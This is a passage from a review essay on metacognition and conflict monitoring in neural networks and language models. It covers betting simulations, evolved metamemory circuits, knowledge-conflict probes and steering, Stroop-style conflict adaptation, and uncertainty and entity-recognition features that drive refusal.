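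In the blindsight simulation, the first network learns to reproduce its input pattern at its output, and its most active output unit counts as its answer. Comparator units with fixed connections subtract each output from the matching input. The second network takes a weighted sum of these differences, and training adjusts the weights so that it bets high when the first network's answer is right and low when that answer is wrong.

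In *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) tested 15 trained networks on familiar patterns and on noisier versions that stood for faint stimuli. They point out that cutting the link between the two networks would have produced bad betting but made the result trivial. In the table, a bet is advantageous if it is high after a right answer or low after a wrong one.

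| | Right answers | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | Advantageous bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 48.5% |
| Networks, familiar patterns | 80% | 63% | 23% | 66% |

Pasquali and colleagues treat 48.5 percent as chance and conclude that the networks, like GY, failed to bet advantageously on noisy patterns. The two middle columns, calculated from their published figures, suggest that the networks imitate GY's low score mostly by betting more cautiously, and much less through a failure of monitoring. GY's bets on faint stimuli did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, whereas the networks were four times as likely to bet high on noisy patterns after a right answer as after a wrong one. As a readout of correctness, the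 networks' bets had an AUROC of 0.64 on noisy patterns and 0.70 on familiar ones, so the monitor lost only a little information. The share of trials with a high bet changed more, falling from 55 to 31 percent, probably because noise widened the gap between input and output whether or not the answer was right.

A second simulation tests whether the monitor can work on a task it has never seen. It models people who memorise letter strings generated by a hidden grammar and can then recognise new grammatical strings, but bet poorly on their judgements. Pasquali and colleagues first trained both networks on random patterns. They let the first network learn only half of these, so that the second could learn to bet high when input and output matched. They then reset the first network, froze the second, and trained the first on the grammar. After short training, 72 percent of its answers were right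 and 56 percent of the bets were advantageous. After long training, the figures were 98 and 65 percent. The frozen betting rule did much worse than always betting high, which would have scored 98 percent after long training, but it still favoured right answers.

The second network reads the first one's hidden units only in a third simulation. The task is a gambling game with four decks of cards that pay out at different rates. Both networks learn at the same time. The first learns from the results of its choices, and the second learns to bet high before a winning card and low before a losing one. When Pasquali and colleagues lowered the second network's learning rate, good betting lagged behind good deck selection, as it does in people. Raising the rate removed the lag without affecting the first network.

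Here the second network can be changed separately from the first, but it may not be monitoring it. It has to predict whether a card will win, and it can do that by learning which decks pay, without representing whether the first network's judgement is accurate. Pasquali and colleagues accept this point. A network with access to another network's internal activity therefore doesn't necessarily monitor it.

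A monitor can also track behaviour instead of internal activity. In *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021) defend the hypothesis that people discover a hidden sequence after noticing a surprising change in their own behaviour, such as pressing a key before the stimulus appears. In experiments they review, people gained more explicit knowledge of a sequence when the task allowed early responses. This benefit disappeared when researchers supplied another explanation for the early responses, such as a lapse of attention.

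All three simulations deal with cases where the answers are good but the betting is poor. *Blind Insight* reports the reverse in people. Participants did no better than chance at judging whether strings were grammatical, yet their confidence distinguished right judgements from wrong ones. This is stronger evidence for a separate source of confidence, because if the answer and the confidence both depended on the strength of one signal, a signal that was useless for answering should be useless for confidence too.

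### A safe option without a confidence module

Pasquali and colleagues contrast their comparator with models that place two cut-offs on a single signal, one to select the answer and another to decide whether to be confident in it. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* (Zhang, Cheng and Yang, 2020) shows how much behaviour such a rule can produce in a single network with 128 recurrent units. The network receives input representing noisy dots moving left or right and must report their direction for a reward. On half of the trials, a third option then appears that offers a smaller but certain reward.

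The network learned by predicting the next event in sequences of stimuli, actions and rewards, and its predictions of the next action served as its choices. The researchers generated the training sequences with a simple rule. Let E be the total evidence so far, positive for left and negative for right, and let t be the number of time steps that the dots were visible. When the safe option is available, the rule takes it unless

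|E| > 5 + 2.5t

and otherwise chooses a direction by the sign of E. If E is 12 after two steps, it exceeds the threshold of 10, and the rule chooses left. If E is 12 after four steps, the threshold is 15, and the rule takes the safe option. This makes sense because a total of 12 that took longer to build up suggests weaker motion.

The trained network took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. It was more accurate on trials where it declined the safe option than on trials where the option was unavailable. Monkeys show both patterns. About 89 of the 128 units distinguished left from right choices before the response. When the network chose the safe option, the activity of these units settled between the levels for their preferred and non-preferred directions. Neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex do the same. Units that track the balance of evidence should behave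 this way, because that balance is near zero on trials that end with the safe option.

Zhang and colleagues describe this behaviour as a form of metacognition, but first-order confidence is enough to explain it. The rule behind the training sequences uses only the total evidence and the elapsed time, which affects the threshold. The researchers did not build a confidence module, but their training sequences included examples of when to be cautious, which limits any claim that caution emerged unaided.

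The trained network might still have developed units that represent the strength of the evidence regardless of its direction, and these could serve as a confidence signal. In a different task in the same paper, about 93 of 128 units varied with the absolute value of the total evidence. Zhang and colleagues do not report this analysis for the task with the safe option.

They also removed the output connections of some units in that other task, in which shapes appear one at a time and the network responds when ready. Disconnecting about 14 units that favoured waiting made the network respond sooner and less accurately, although 89 percent of its choices still agreed with the evidence it had seen. Disconnecting units that favoured one direction biased its choices without changing their timing. Repeating the experiment in the task with the safe option could show whether caution depends on separate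 units or on the units that choose a direction.

### Suppressing the irrelevant stimulus

Conflict raises a similar question, because a network might resolve it without measuring it. Hajnal, Tran and colleagues (*Shifts in attention drive context-dependent subspace encoding in anterior cingulate cortex*, 2024) studied mice that saw a striped pattern and heard a tone at the same time. Each stimulus meant either "lick" or "don't lick", but only one sense was relevant during a block of trials. Individual trials included no cue indicating which sense was relevant. On incongruent trials, the two stimuli called for opposite responses.

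The researchers recorded from the anterior cingulate, the region where Botvinick and colleagues placed their conflict monitor. They could decode both stimuli from its activity soon after they appeared, but could then decode the irrelevant one less accurately. This decline was weaker during periods when the mice performed inconsistently. The primary visual cortex showed no such difference between relevant and irrelevant stimuli.

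To study a possible mechanism, Hajnal and colleagues trained networks of 30 recurrent units on sequences of five trials. The inputs were the two stimuli and whether the previous trial was rewarded or punished. The training error came only from the fifth decision, so a network had to use the earlier trials to infer which sense was relevant. Of 100 networks, 88 got more than 90 percent of decisions right. These networks, too, suppressed activity related to the irrelevant stimulus.

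To find the source of this suppression, the researchers sorted the units by how much more input they received from vision than from hearing and arranged the recurrent weights in that order. The weights looked largely unstructured, with some self-excitation and traces of inhibition between the most visual and most auditory units. The researchers then raised the weight matrix to powers up to the sixth, which approximates how activity spreads from the arrival of the stimulus to the decision. This showed a clear pattern of the visual and auditory groups each exciting themselves and inhibiting the other.

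As a simplified example of how such weights favour one stimulus, suppose each group excites itself with a weight of 0.6 and inhibits the other with a weight of −0.4. If the visual group starts at 1.0 and the auditory group at 0.8, their activities are 0.28 and 0.08 after one step and about 0.1 and −0.1 after six. Their shared activity has disappeared, but the difference between them remains, so a small head start for the relevant group decides the outcome. The sixth power makes the real weights look more orderly than they are, because repeated multiplication brings out a matrix's strongest pattern. It also ignores the units' nonlinear responses.

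The head start comes from the network's memory of which sense is relevant. Units with stronger visual input were more active throughout visual blocks, and those with stronger auditory input throughout auditory blocks. The correlation between a unit's rank by input and its block preference was 0.97 in the networks, 0.40 in the anterior cingulate and 0.06 in the visual cortex (ignoring the sign, which depends on the sorting order). In the anterior cingulate, the relation was present before the stimuli appeared. Hajnal and colleagues conclude that the same recurrent weights maintain the context and suppress the irrelevant stimulus.

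Nothing in this analysis needs to be called a conflict monitor. In Botvinick and colleagues' model, a unit measures conflict, and its output then strengthens control. Here, the context sets up the suppression in advance, so it is present from the first time step of the stimulus. The inhibition also operates on congruent trials, when there is no conflict.

The best place to look for a conflict signal would be the step that updates the context. Only incongruent trials reveal which sense is relevant, because on congruent trials both stimuli predict the same result. Let v and a be the instructions from vision and hearing, with +1 for "lick" and −1 for "don't lick", and let y be the response that turned out to be correct. Then

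evidence that vision is relevant = y(v − a) / 2

This is +1 if only the visual instruction was correct, −1 if only the auditory one was, and 0 if they agreed. A network following this rule would learn only from conflicting trials and would not need a unit that signals conflict. Hajnal and colleagues decoded context, stimuli and decisions, but not conflict, so their results don't show whether the networks also carry a conflict signal.

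### An evolved network that declines a memory test

A network can also acquire a monitoring circuit that nobody specified. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) ran simulated evolution on a population of 300 networks for 1,000 generations, with the highest-scoring networks producing slightly altered copies. Each network sees one of five patterns, such as 00001, and has to recognise it after a delay. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. On two thirds of trials, the network can decline the test and receive 0.3 points instead.

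One of ten evolutionary runs produced networks that met the study's strictest criterion for metamemory, the ability to monitor one's own memory. After a long delay, the network analysed got 36 percent of compulsory tests on the pattern 00001 right. When it could decline, it took 27 percent of the tests and got 83.5 percent of those right. It would have scored 17.5 percent on the tests it declined, slightly below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Declining selectively earned it about 0.44 points per trial, compared with 0.36 for taking every test. Results for the other four patterns were similar, so the network wasn't simply avoiding a difficult pattern.

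The circuit depends on modulatory neurons, which change how quickly other connections learn, so weights can change within a single trial. It works as follows:

- When the pattern appears, two modulatory neurons switch on learning in the connections from the five pattern inputs to a third modulatory neuron. The signs of those five weights store the pattern.
- During the delay, the signals from the first two neurons cancel out, which stops learning and protects the memory. Noise sometimes upsets this balance, and the weights then drift towards their minimum of −10.
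- When the network has to choose, all five pattern inputs receive the same value, 0.25, and another input signals that it is time to choose. The third modulatory neuron adds up the weighted inputs.
- If the sum is negative, this neuron changes the connections to a "declining" neuron, which becomes active, and the network declines the test.

Suppose that an intact memory has one weight of +10 and four of −10, and that the choice signal adds 10. The sum is then 0.25 × (10 − 40) + 10 = 2.5, whichever of the five patterns the network has stored. If the memory has decayed and all five weights are −10, the sum is −2.5. The third modulatory neuron therefore responds to whether a memory is present, not to which pattern it holds. Its activity is a monitoring signal, and the changes it makes to the declining neuron's connections are a control process.

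The two are not fully separate, though. If the choice signal added only 7, the sum for an intact memory would be −0.5, and the network would decline even when it remembered the pattern. The stored weights would be the same, but the monitoring neuron's output would change along with the policy. The same neuron also helps select the answer during the test, so removing it would probably impair both recognition and the ability to decline. Yamato and colleagues map the circuit onto Nelson and Narens's object level and meta level, but they call the match approximate. The researchers also helped evolution by providing modulatory neurons and the constant input, which they expected the network to use to check its memory.

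Yamato and colleagues also describe a simpler circuit that would behave the same way. It would check the memory and use the result directly, without first storing a judgement about the memory in another set of connections. By their criteria, this circuit refers to its own memory but has no second-order representation of it. In their earlier work, some evolved networks did not check the memory at all. One type declined patterns that were hard to remember, and another responded to general disturbance in the network.

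Caution about uncertain answers is therefore weak evidence of a separate monitor. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* raises a similar doubt about its gambling task, which was adapted from animal research and may not require metacognitive monitoring. Zhang and colleagues' training rule supports that doubt, since a running total and a clock are enough to produce the behaviour. The networks with comparators show that a separate monitor is possible, and the evolved circuit shows that one can arise without a designer specifying its connections. A language model that abstains on hard questions could do so with or without a separate monitor.

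## Conflict signals in language and vision-language models

Yamato and colleagues could trace the connections in their evolved network, but a language model has billions of connections, too many to trace this way. To study how a language model handles conflict, researchers instead give it a question on which two sources disagree and look for signs of the disagreement in the residual stream. Most often, one source is a passage in the prompt and the other is what the model learned in training, as with the passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

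### A supplied passage against the model's memory

Zhao, Du and colleagues started this line of work with *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024). They first asked a model each question without a passage to find out which answer it had memorised, then asked again with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. They trained a logistic probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of passage. The training and test sets had no questions in common.

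On Llama3-8B and the NQSwap dataset, the probe was no better than guessing in the earliest layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90 percent at layer 14 and then fell slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQSwap and two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA. A second probe, given only the contradicting passages, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. It was most accurate at around layers 16 and 17. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects a conflict before selecting which source to follow.

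The two peaks don't establish that order, though. A probe's accuracy peaks where its target is easiest to read with a weighted sum, and the two probes had different targets. The same peaks could appear without a separate detection step feeding the decision, if the model compared the two answers over several layers and the mismatch became readable early in the comparison but the winner only near its end.

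It is also unclear whether the first probe detects two answers competing. NQSwap creates contradictions by replacing the answer's name in a passage with another name. The altered passage is usually false and may read oddly, so the probe could succeed by recognising false or odd text even if the memorised answer never became active. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on altered passages about facts the model never learned. Those passages would be just as false, but the model would have no memory that they could contradict.

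*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives some evidence that such probes do not depend entirely on one dataset. Its conflict probes were trained on datasets made for editing a model's knowledge, and they also worked on retrieved documents. The system then wraps each conflicting statement in markers before the model answers. Because an added program uses the signal here, this does not show whether the network uses it by itself.

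### Steering the model towards one source

If a model's activity reveals which source will win, changing that activity might change the winner. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. Their method, SPARE, works as follows:

- Run the model on contradicting passages and sort the runs by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.
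- Convert the activity at the last token into autoencoder features, and keep the few that best predict which answer the model gave.
- Assign each of these features to the answer for which it was more active, and record its average value in those runs.
- To push a new run towards memory, subtract the passage features and raise the memory features to their averages. To push it towards the passage, do the reverse.

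Suppose a passage feature has an average of 3. The method subtracts 3 if the feature's current value is 5, but only 2 if its current value is 2. A memory feature with an average of 4 and a current value of 1 gets 3 added, while one already at 6 stays the same. A separate setting scales the whole edit up or down. In Gemma2-9B, the edit involved less than 0.05 percent of the features in the chosen layers.

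The table shows how often each model gave the desired answer to questions with a contradicting passage, before and after steering.

| Model and dataset | Memorised answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQSwap | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama3-8B, Macnoise | 19.0% → 30.7% | 69.4% → 92.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, NQSwap | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, Macnoise | 17.1% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 88.0% |

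The method worked best in the middle layers, where conflict was also easiest to read. It worked only when Zhao and colleagues both subtracted and added features. With subtraction alone, the model gave neither answer, and with addition alone, it did worse than with no intervention. The features therefore probably don't simply switch the model between two finished answers.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their conflict probe on the edited activity. Conflict immediately became harder to detect when they pushed Llama3-8B towards memory at layer 15, and easier when they pushed it towards the passage. They designed these edits to change the model's policy, but the edits also changed the monitoring signal, so this experiment does not show that the two can be changed separately.

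The conflict signal and the model's policy for using the passage may be linked inside the model, since a model that disregards the passage has less conflict to resolve. But the probe reads the same residual stream that the edit altered, so some of the change in the signal may come directly from the edit's component along the probe's direction. Removing that component would show whether steering still works and whether the signal still changes in later layers.

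### Conflicts between passages and within memory

Two passages supplied to a model can also contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 cases of six types, including misinformation, outdated facts and faulty chains of inference. They found that linear readouts of Llama-3.1-8B's activity could detect the conflicts, and that different types became readable at different depths. But the seven models tested on resolving the conflicts, which included GPT-5 and other leading models of 2025, did poorly. The best accuracy was 68 percent on outdated facts and 44 percent on faulty inferences.

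The models also relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised passages about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69 percent of the measured influence on the summary. To correct this, Yang and colleagues recorded the model's activity on each passage alone, averaged the results, and pushed its activity on the combined passages in the direction of the average. This improved both accuracy and balance. The correction does not use the conflict readout, and the original bias suggests that the model made little use of the conflict information either.

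A model can contradict itself because its training texts contain conflicting claims. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied four models and found that such conflicts often arise and end in the final layers. Interventions were much less effective on real conflicts than on synthetic ones. Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handles conflict and suggest that separate circuits encode the competing facts. If so, competition alone could settle a conflict, much as it did between the visual and auditory groups in Hajnal and colleagues' networks.

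Most evidence on conflicting instructions so far is behavioural. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models had to follow two incompatible personas. They acknowledged the conflict in 72 percent of responses when asked whether both personas could be satisfied, but in only 22 percent of ordinary answers. The models can evidently recognise the conflict, but the direct question prompts a comparison that they may not otherwise make. The higher figure therefore does not show that a conflict signal was present during the ordinary answers.

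### Conflict during long reasoning about images

A model that reasons for hundreds of words may run into a conflict at any point. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict token by token in three vision-language models, using three kinds of material.

| Sources in conflict | Material |
|---|---|
| Image and text | Photographs with misleading descriptions |
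| Image and prior knowledge | Generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand |
| Text and prior knowledge | Questions about common misconceptions, with wrong answers suggested in the prompt |

Tang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split about 7,500 reasoning transcripts into short claims and label each one as supported or as an example of one of the three conflicts. People checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers then trained a linear probe to sort tokens into the same four classes. The probe worked best around layer 20 of 28 in the two 7-billion-parameter models and at layer 39 of 40 in the 11-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues describe both depths as mid-to-late processing, but layer 39 is almost the last layer.

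The probe's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99 when Tang and colleagues took its highest score within each labelled claim. It did worse on single tokens, missing 47 percent of conflict tokens and raising a false alarm on 11 percent of the others. If 5 percent of tokens involve a conflict, which is close to the rate in these transcripts, about four out of five alarms would be false.

A bigger problem is that the probe may detect errors more than conflict. GPT-5 mostly labeled a claim as a conflict when it was false, for example because it contradicted the image or was based on a wrong suggestion in the prompt. If the model had to resolve a conflict between the image and a misleading description, and correctly followed the image, its claim counted as supported.

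The probe's ability to tell the three types of conflict apart is also hard to interpret, because each type had its own question source and prompt style. In two models, counting the probe's predictions over a whole transcript correctly identified every conflict between text and prior knowledge. A probe that only detected questions about common misconceptions could have produced the same result. A fairer test would use the same images and questions for every type and change only which sources disagree.

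Tang and colleagues then added a steering vector at the conflict layer, with mixed effects. In R1-Onevision, one of the smaller models, the vector reduced the share of tokens that the probe flagged from 10 to 7 percent when image and text conflicted, but raised it from 15 to 20 percent when text and prior knowledge conflicted.

Probe-guided decoding did better. At each step, it ran the probe on the activity that each of the model's five most likely next tokens would produce, and favoured tokens with a low predicted chance of conflict. For disagreements between image and text, this cut R1-Onevision's flagged share from 10 to 2 percent. But the same probe helped choose the tokens and scored the result, so some reduction was almost guaranteed.

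Better evidence comes from a separate language model that checked the claims in the answers and found about 30 percent fewer obvious errors with probe-guided decoding. The interventions were much better at making models follow the accurate source than at making them follow the inaccurate one. As with the retrieval system, though, an added program read the signal and acted on it, so the improvement doesn't show that the network would use the signal unaided.

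### Stroop interference and conflict adaptation

The Stroop task gives researchers closer control over the conflict, because they can change the word and its ink colour independently. *CogBattery* (2026) reports strong interference in models on a text version of the task. Their accuracy fell from 93 percent when word and colour matched to 56 percent when they did not, while people's fell from 98 to 93 percent. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was still larger than in people, but by a smaller margin.

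Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, found interference in 47 vision-language models across seven kinds of conflict task, and larger models generally performed better. On the hardest tasks, which combined several conflicts, small models scored around chance and larger ones scored below it, which suggests that the distractor drove the larger models' answers. These results can be explained without a conflict monitor, since two competing responses are enough to produce interference.

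Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for conflict adaptation, which psychologists have taken as a sign of monitoring. In this effect, people usually handle a mismatched word better if the previous word was also mismatched. The conflict-monitoring theory explains this as conflict on one trial strengthening control on the next.

Each of Hu's images contained two colour words, either side by side or one above the other. Hu instructed the model to name both ink colours in order and not to read the words. The images used six colours, and no colour appeared in both words, whether as ink or as meaning. For each layout, 120 images had a word that matched its ink followed by one that didn't, and 360 had two mismatched words. Hu measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct second colour.

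Of 13 models from four families, 12 assigned a higher probability to the correct colour of a mismatched second word when the first word was also mismatched. This held for both layouts. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which answered every question correctly. Hu suggests that the task was too easy for it. This is plausible but incomplete, because the 32B version also answered every question correctly and still showed the effect.

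To find the features involved, Hu applied transcoders to InternVL 3.5 4B, a smaller vision-language model. For images with a mismatched second word, Hu subtracted the average feature activity after a matching first word from the average after a mismatched first word. By grouping features that were active together, Hu found a set in layers 24 and 25 that was more active after a mismatched word. Hu then set these features to zero.

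| First word | Second word | Errors on second word before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Mismatched | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect when the second word matched its ink.

### Monitor, controller or both

Hu's ablation shows that the model needs something in this activity to name the ink colour of a mismatched word, but not whether the features measure conflict, help to resolve it, or both. Conflict-monitoring theory predicts that conflict is greatest on a mismatched word that follows a matching one, because control has relaxed, while the control that resolves it is greatest on a mismatched word that follows another mismatched one. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) describes brain-imaging studies that use this contrast to separate regions that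 detect conflict from regions that resolve it.

By that standard, Hu's features look more like a controller, because they were more active after a mismatched word, when the model made fewer errors. But a monitor that added up the conflict in the whole image would show the same pattern, because a second mismatched word adds a second conflict and the model receives the whole image before it starts to answer. Researchers could test this by putting the additional mismatched word after the word of interest. The features' activity would still rise if they tracked total conflict, but not if they reflected control carried over from an earlier answer.

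The small effect on matching words is weak evidence that the features are specific to conflict. Even if the ablation damaged the model's general ability to perceive or name ink colours, the model could still answer correctly on matching words by reading them. Testing neutral words, such as "table" in red ink, would reveal such damage because reading the word does not give the colour.

The ablation may have damaged the model more broadly. Afterwards, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before. The features also have no clear interpretation and are dense, meaning they are active in many unrelated contexts, so zero may be an abnormal value for them. Hu does not report removing random features for comparison. A suitable control would remove the same number of features from the same layers, matched for how often and how strongly they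 are active.

The transcoders add further uncertainty because they were trained on Qwen 3 4B, the base language model for InternVL's language component, and later training on images changed the weights. Hu acknowledges this and argues that the ablation results show the features are still meaningful. The results do show that the removed activity matters, but a feature learned from one set of weights may combine several functions in another. The same issue affects Hu's finding that more features respond to the word than to the ink colour in early layers, and more to the ink colour in later ones. These counts are hard to compare because a dictionary learned from text may divide words more finely than colours.

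The benefit of a preceding conflict remained after the ablation. The difference in error rates between the two rows of the table grew from 15.0 to 38.4 percentage points, though this partly reflects the higher overall error rate. Before the ablation, the odds of an error were about 8 times as high after a matching word as after a mismatched one, and afterwards they were still about 5.5 times as high. Hu's features may contribute to the effect, but much of it must come from elsewhere. In people, by contrast, Duthoo and colleagues cite a study in which surgically removing tissue from the dorsal anterior cingulate abolished the sequence effect.

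### Other explanations for the sequence effect

Psychologists have argued over whether the sequence effect reflects conflict adaptation at all. Duthoo and colleagues review several rival accounts, and Hu's design addresses some of them better than others.

One account attributes the sequence effect to feature repetition. People store a stimulus and their response together in memory, so when only part of that combination repeats, they recall the wrong match for it and respond more slowly. In a task with only two colours, two mismatched trials in a row repeat every feature or change every feature, whereas a switch between matching and mismatched trials always repeats some features and changes others. In some experiments, the sequence effect disappeared once researchers excluded repetitions. This account cannot easily explain Hu's results, because the two words in an image never shared a colour.

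Learned contingencies are another possible explanation. Experimenters often make half the trials match in a task with four colours, so each word appears in its own colour three times as often as in any other, and people can learn to use the word as a clue to the colour. Duthoo and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the sequence effect appeared when half the trials matched but not when a quarter did, which is the proportion random pairing would produce. In Hu's images, the second word appeared in its own colour 24 percent of the time and in each other colour about 15 percent of the time. A model with fixed weights cannot learn this pattern from one image to the next if each image is a separate prompt.

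However, a model can pick up a pattern within a single prompt. When the first word is "red" in red ink, the correct answer repeats the word, and the model may continue that pattern by reading the second word too. When the first word is "red" in blue ink, the correct answer is "blue", which doesn't fit that pattern. This resembles repetition expectancy, Duthoo and colleagues' term for people's expectation that the next trial will be the same type as the last.

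The first answer could also clarify the task. When a word matches its ink colour, "name the ink" and "read the word" give the same answer, so only a mismatched word distinguishes the two tasks. Similarly, Hajnal and colleagues' mice could learn which sense was relevant only from incongruent trials. Hu accepts that conflict may help models understand what the task requires. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) provides some support. It asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names. Most models did much worse on mismatched words. Interference persisted with other wordings, but its size depended on how specific the prompt was. Hu's instructions were more explicit, so misunderstanding is less likely but still possible.

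Duthoo and colleagues report a robust sequence effect in people, even in a six-colour Stroop experiment that removed both repetitions and contingencies. In a comparable test for models, the model would name only the second colour, so that it could not copy a pattern from its first answer. Researchers could also begin every prompt with a worked example in which the word and ink disagree. If a mismatched first word helps mainly by clarifying the task, it should help less once the example has made the rule clear, but if it helps through conflict adaptation, the benefit should remain.

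## Uncertainty signals in language models

Researchers use "uncertainty" to mean at least three things: a flat distribution over the next token, disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, and a failure to recognise the subject of a question. These often occur together, but a signal for one does not necessarily indicate the others.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Measuring the entropy of the next token, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, takes one run of the model, whereas semantic entropy takes many. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

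SE = −Σ q(g) log q(g)

where q(g) is the share of answers in group g. "Paris" and "It's in Paris" belong to the same group, so differences in wording do not count.

Suppose a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model begins its answer with "Paris", "It", "The" or "In", each with probability 0.25. The first token has high entropy, but every answer gives Paris. If the user instead asks when an obscure clergyman was born, the model begins with "He" 99 percent of the time and with "Records" otherwise. The first token now has low entropy, but ten sampled answers give 1731 four times, 1742 three times, 1750 twice and 1765 once.

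| Question | Entropy of first token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | 1.39 | 0 |
| When was the clergyman born? | 0.06 | 1.28 |

In the clergyman example, token entropy would rise at the year, so anyone using token probabilities has to choose the right token. Semantic entropy avoids that choice, but it stays low if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Semantic entropy also describes a set of runs, so a single run may not contain information about it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trained probes on the activity of a small Qwen model. The probes recovered labels based on semantic entropy, more accurately in deeper layers. One run therefore carries some information about how much other runs would vary, although a probe could get part of that information from the type of question.

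A model that has this information cannot necessarily report it. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Its ratings improved greatly when they forced it to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. They suggest that the reasoning lets the model explore alternative answers, as repeated sampling does. If so, part of the useful signal may not exist until the model has generated some text.

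Recognition differs from the other signals because it concerns the question and can occur before the model has computed any answer. A model may recognise a famous footballer but be unable to give his shoe size. It may also fail to recognise an invented footballer but give the same birthplace for him in every run.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in two sizes of Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

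They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. To find features that detect unknown subjects, they scored each one by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names on which it was active. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest. A feature that scores 0.6 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players but 0.2 on songs, so the method tends to select features that respond to unfamiliarity in general.

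The features that best distinguished known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names look odd, so the second feature could be responding to unusual spelling or phrasing. A better test used the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown subjects were more active on these titles, and those for known subjects were less active.

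A model that recognises a subject may still answer a question about it wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict mistakes. They used the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, and kept only the questions it tried to answer. One feature, recorded just before the answer began, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

In ordinary text, that feature responds to passages about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model may use the same representation for missing information in the world and for gaps in its own knowledge. But with an AUROC of 0.73, the feature misses many mistakes, and measuring how much it adds would require comparing it with the model's output probabilities.

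### From recognition to refusal

Developers often train chat models to say that they lack information when they can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether this behaviour depends on recognition by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with features they had found in the base version, which lacked this training.

On 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding the "unknown" direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the instruction made the chat model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In individual examples, the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, and the "known" direction made it invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

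Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which examines abstention in Gemma 3 27B, used vectors between 1.5 and 6 percent of the residual-stream vector's length. Ferrando and colleagues included ten random features at the same strength as a control, but steering this strong is still limited evidence about what the model does without steering.

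Their ablation is more convincing because it adds no oversized vector. They subtracted the part along the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write to that direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so the signal apparently existed before the chat model learned to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that later training made use of this existing mechanism. This is some evidence that the signal is separable from the policy for responding to it, because training seems to have added a new response to a signal the model already had. Stronger evidence would need measurements of the signal on the same names before and after that training, which may have changed the signal too.

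The same features also affect what the model reports about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given subject and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The "unknown" direction moved the answer towards "No" on known subjects, and the "known" direction moved it slightly towards "Yes" on unknown ones. Without steering, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown subjects, so its internal features were a more reliable sign of whether it knew a subject than its answer was.

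### How recognition changes recall

The recognition features also affect how much the model recalls about a subject. When someone asks a factual question, early layers gather the parts of the subject's name at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy facts about the subject from there to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Ferrando and colleagues confirmed this route in Gemma 2 by patching activity from questions about known subjects into questions about unknown ones.

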